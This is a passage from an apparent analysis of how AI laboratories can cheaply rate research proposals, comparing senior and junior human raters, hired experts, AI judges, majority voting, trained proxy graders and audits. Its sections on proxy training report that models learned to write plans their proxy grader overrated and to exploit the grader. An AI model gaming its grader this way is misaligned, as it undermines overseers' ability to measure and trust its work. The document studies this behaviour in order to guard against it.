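These sums are small compared with the cost of a research project. A Fellow costs about $124,000 for four months, including compute. If the better of two such projects is worth more than the other by 10% of that cost, D is $12,400, and a senior rater pays for herself even with an advantage of 2 points.

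The same rule limits the use of very expensive raters. If Matt Deitke's marginal hour is worth $5,200, he should be compared with a typical senior researcher, whose marginal hour is worth $330. If he has a 5-point advantage over that researcher, he is worth using only when D exceeds about $26,000.

### Replacing one good vote with thirteen cheap ones

A laboratory can also ask several cheaper raters and follow the majority. Suppose each is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, so that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. A majority of 13 is right when at least seven of them are:

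P = Σ C(13, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹³⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 13.

Thirteen votes from the cheaper rater are together about as good as one vote from someone who is right 77% of the time, so the cheaper rater is the better buy only if each vote costs less than a thirteenth as much. If both raters take the same time per vote and the better one costs $642 an hour, the cheaper one has to cost less than $49 an hour.

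The number of votes depends heavily on how good each one is:

| Each cheap vote is right | Votes needed to reach 77% | Most that an hour of cheap rating can cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No number is enough | – |
| 55% | 55 | $12 |
| 60% | 13 | $49 |
| 65% | 7 | $92 |
| 70% | 3 | $214 |

A Fellow at $96 an hour is too expensive for this purpose at 60% accuracy but a good buy at 70%. A laboratory can't tell which case applies unless it knows its junior researchers' accuracy to within a few percentage points.

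### When the voters make the same mistake

Thirteen raters who all like polished writing will all prefer the same well-written bad proposal, and adding a fourteenth with the same taste won't help. To see the size of the effect, suppose that the raters all share one opinion on some fraction of pairs and judge independently on the rest, and that each rater is right 60% of the time on both kinds of pair.

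| Pairs on which all raters share an opinion | 13 votes | 101 votes | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 98% | 100% |
| 25% | 73% | 88% | 90% |
| 50% | 69% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% | 64% | 69% | 70% |
| All | 60% | 60% | 60% |

When raters share an opinion on half the pairs, matching the 77% takes about 59 votes instead of 13. If they share an opinion on more than 57.5% of pairs, no number of votes can match it.

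AI models seem to share mistakes. In Baig and colleagues' tests on TASTE, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its prompt, despite instructions not to. Judging by the models' own explanations, the prompt drove 42% of their predictions when both proposals answered the same prompt, compared with 5% when the prompts differed. Removing the prompt raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 same-prompt pairs, or about three pairs.

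Baig and colleagues report that the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of all 92 pairs and in 69% of the 74 pairs with different prompts. If both figures come from the same test, it was right on only about 23% of the other 18 pairs. More votes make this kind of error worse, because a majority of 13 independent votes, each right 23% of the time, would be right less than 2% of the time.

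Models from different companies can also come up with the same ideas. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language models and asked for five small follow-up experiments on each. For one paper, the four larger models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked both alone and in teams, and all eight attempts began with the same experiment. Teams cost about $24 for each set of five experiments, compared with $15 for a single agent, and their proposals weren't clearly better overall.

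Training makes errors that raters share more common because it rewards the model for output that triggers them. If every rater overvalues a long list of control experiments, the model will learn to write long lists, and the raters will soon overrate most of what they read. Independent errors do much less damage, since they tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings.

### Juniors, hired experts and models

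The substitutes differ greatly in price:

| Rater | Price of an hour | Ten-minute rating |
|---|---|---|
| Average Anthropic employee | $642 | $107 |
| Researcher with about 2.5 years in AI safety, hired for a study | $150 | $25 |
| Outside expert in machine learning, hired for a study | $119 | $20 |
| Fellow at a frontier laboratory | $96 | $16 |
| Doctoral student or postdoc, paid per review | $47 | $8 |
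| AI model | – | Under $1 |

Junior researchers may be closer to seniors in accuracy than their pay suggests. TASTE's 77% came from researchers with at most four years of experience in AI safety, with the help of discussion and strict filtering. Nobody has tested whether a senior researcher working alone would reach 77% in ten minutes, so the 17-point advantage in the first table is an assumption.

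A laboratory could measure the gap between its own senior researchers and Fellows by having both groups rate the same 200 proposals, having agents carry out the proposals, and comparing both sets of ratings with the results. The seniors' time would cost about $21,400. Ideally, raters would have enough time to form a considered opinion. A reader of the LessWrong post by Baig and colleagues objected that ten minutes per proposal was too little for that, and seniors might gain more than juniors from an extra half hour.

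With **hired experts**, the laboratory gives up only their fee and the time spent finding and briefing them, because they don't do research for it. Researchers recently paid specialists in AI the $119 and $150 shown in the table. At those rates, 13 experts who are each right 60% of the time cost more than one $642 researcher, but three who are each right 70% of the time cost less. But a laboratory may not want to show outsiders its unpublished plans. And if the expert would otherwise have done alignment research at a non-profit, society loses that research even though the laboratory doesn't pay for the loss.

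Models are cheap enough to ask thousands of times. The models on TASTE used up to several thousand tokens (pieces of text) per judgement, and 5,000 tokens would cost 25 cents at an assumed $50 per million. But in August 2026, the 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested scored only about 41% to 60%, against an estimated 77% for researchers. With only 92 pairs, each score could be off by about ten points either way, and only Fable 5 was distinguishable from guessing.

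Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, because Fable 5 did better on pairs with different prompts. But general ability doesn't seem to be enough for this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at working as agents.

Some of the failure may come from how people prompt the models. Fable 5 scored 48% when told to think briefly and 60% at its highest effort, though four other leading models didn't improve consistently with more effort. Changing the order of two proposals shifted models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged over both orders, which removes a simple preference for whichever proposal comes first, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score worst.

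By contrast, a senior researcher shouldn't spend time choosing between experiments that a model can run and score itself. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that leading models' compute multiplier on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

For small experiments, it may be cheaper to run every proposal than to rate them. In Kanke's study, an agent attempted every proposed experiment, using one A100 chip for at most 45 minutes each. At assumed rates of $2 an hour for the chip and $22 an hour for the agent, five experiments cost up to $90. A researcher at $642 an hour would need 50 minutes to rate the five proposals, at a cost of $535. The agents' own rankings were of little use for choosing between proposals. An agent's top choice matched the reviewers' highest-valued experiment more often than a random pick would, but Kanke couldn't show that it did better than the experiment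 the agent had written first.

The reviewers in that study were also AI models, and they judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. A person still has to decide what a result means and whether it justifies a larger project.

### Training with a tenth of the ratings

Training takes thousands of ratings, compared with a few for choosing a project, so a laboratory has more to gain from a method that needs fewer ratings for training. Ye and Benton measured the possible saving for alignment experiment plans, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in place of the human expert.

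When Opus graded every plan, the average grade rose by 18 points out of 100. Ye and Benton then tried to get the same improvement using a copy of the model in training, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the grader. In the cheapest version, the copy used only the expert's grading instructions. In others, it received rubrics that Opus wrote after comparing its own grades with the copy's. In the most successful version, they trained the copy on Opus's full written assessments.

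The costs in the table assume that human experts do the grading, at ten minutes a plan and $642 an hour.

| Method | Share of the 18-point gain | Expert judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grades every plan | 100% | About 100,000 | $10.7 million |
| Proxy trained on the expert's assessments | 100% | About 10,000 | $1.1 million |
| Proxy with the expert's instructions only | 39% | Only for regular checks | – |
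| Proxy with the expert's rubrics | 35% | About 3,300 | $360,000 |
| No training, only better instructions for the writer | 25% | Roughly 100 to 1,000 | $11,000 to $107,000 |

The trained proxy saves about $9.6 million. Ten minutes is quick for grading a 1,000-word plan, and both costs would triple if it took half an hour. The proxy also requires written reasons, and if those added 15 minutes per judgement, 10,000 judgements would cost about $2.7 million, still a quarter of the cost of grading every plan at ten minutes each.

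The saving depends on buying enough expert assessments. In a parallel experiment on short stories, training the proxy on a small number of assessments reduced its agreement with the expert. Ye and Benton therefore recommend a large first batch. The smallest batch they tried for experiment plans was 3,000 assessments, which would cost $321,000, so a small non-profit may do better to leave the proxy untrained.

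Averaging cheap grades did not solve the problem. The proxies with rubrics graded each plan several times, and Ye and Benton combined the three rubrics that agreed most with the expert. This made the grades less noisy, but the model being trained still learned to write plans that the proxy overrated. As with repeated votes, extra grades from the same model averaged out its random errors but not the errors that all its grades shared.

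Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and human experts would be harder to imitate than Opus. The tenfold saving is good evidence that a laboratory doesn't need an expert to grade every plan, but 10,000 graded plans could easily be too few when the graders are people. If each plan needed four raters, the bill would rise from $1.1 million to $4.3 million.

Whether those raters should be senior depends on what the trained model will do. Using researchers at $642 an hour instead of Fellows at $96 an hour for 10,000 ratings costs about $910,000 more. If the model then plans $100 million worth of research, the senior researchers' ratings have to make that research 0.9% more valuable to cover the extra cost. That seems likely if they notice errors that Fellows consistently miss, and unlikely if their ratings are only a little less noisy, since noise matters less over 10,000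 ratings.

### Rubrics, audits and disputed cases

Senior raters can produce 600 routine scores in 100 hours, at a cost of $64,200. They could instead spend those hours explaining what good work looks like, checking samples of the cheaper raters' work and settling those raters' disagreements.

The evidence on rubrics is mixed. A rubric written for human raters helped most models on TASTE, raising Fable 5 from 46% to 60%. But in Ye and Benton's experiment, the rubrics did slightly worse than the plain grading instructions. Before relying on a rubric, a laboratory can write it and test it in a few hours on plans that experts have already rated.

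Writing detailed instructions for the agent doing the research looks like a better use of a senior researcher's time. Li and colleagues had an agent build tests, where a lower score meant a harder and better test. On one of them, Claude Opus 5 scored 83.1 out of 100 when the agent had built the test from a one-sentence instruction, and 65.9 when it had worked from detailed instructions and chosen sources. If the detailed instructions took a senior researcher 20 hours, they cost as much as 120 routine ratings and improved everything the agent built afterwards.

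**Audits** protect the money already spent on training. Ye and Benton checked whether a prompted proxy was still working by having the expert grade about 100 new plans after every 50 training steps. Each check would take a senior researcher about 17 hours and cost $10,700 at $642 an hour. They found it hard to undo the damage once a model had learned to exploit its grader, so a laboratory that skips a check risks having to repeat the training. Their trained proxies were more robust and needed less frequent checks.

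Models can do part of the auditing. In Li and colleagues' project, an AI reviewer found that one test revealed its answers and that a file saved as a book chapter was really a university school's home page. But the reviewer was the same model that had built the tests, so it may have missed errors that the model is prone to in both roles. A senior auditor's time is better spent looking for those errors.

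**Disputed cases** save money when a decision follows directly from the rating. Suppose two Fellows judge each pair, a senior researcher decides when they disagree, and their accuracies are again 60% and 77%. With independent errors:

- The Fellows disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of pairs.
- They are both right on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%.
- The final choice is right on 36% + 48% × 0.77 = 73%.
- The average cost is 2 × $32 + 48% × $214 = $167 a pair.

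Asking the senior researcher about every pair would cost $214 and give the right answer 77% of the time. The extra $47 raises accuracy by 4 percentage points, so it is worth paying when D is more than about $1,200. The real advantage of having her settle the Fellows' disagreements may be smaller, because the pairs they disagree on are probably hard for her too.

This arrangement looks cheaper but is less accurate when the raters make the same errors. If the Fellows share an opinion on half the pairs, they disagree on only 24% and the cost falls to $115, but the final choice is right only 66% of the time. The senior researcher never sees the pairs that both Fellows get wrong. A laboratory that uses her to settle disputes should therefore also give her a random sample of the pairs on which the cheaper raters agreed.

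Disputed cases may be no better than random ones for training a proxy. Ye and Benton gave the story-writing proxy either the examples on which its own grades varied most or those on which it differed most from the expert. Neither method made it agree with the expert more than random examples did. They tested this only on proxies that learned from a handful of examples in their instructions, so disputed cases might still help a proxy that trains on thousands. Until someone tests that, a laboratory can choose training examples at random and save the disputed cases for decisions about which research to fund.
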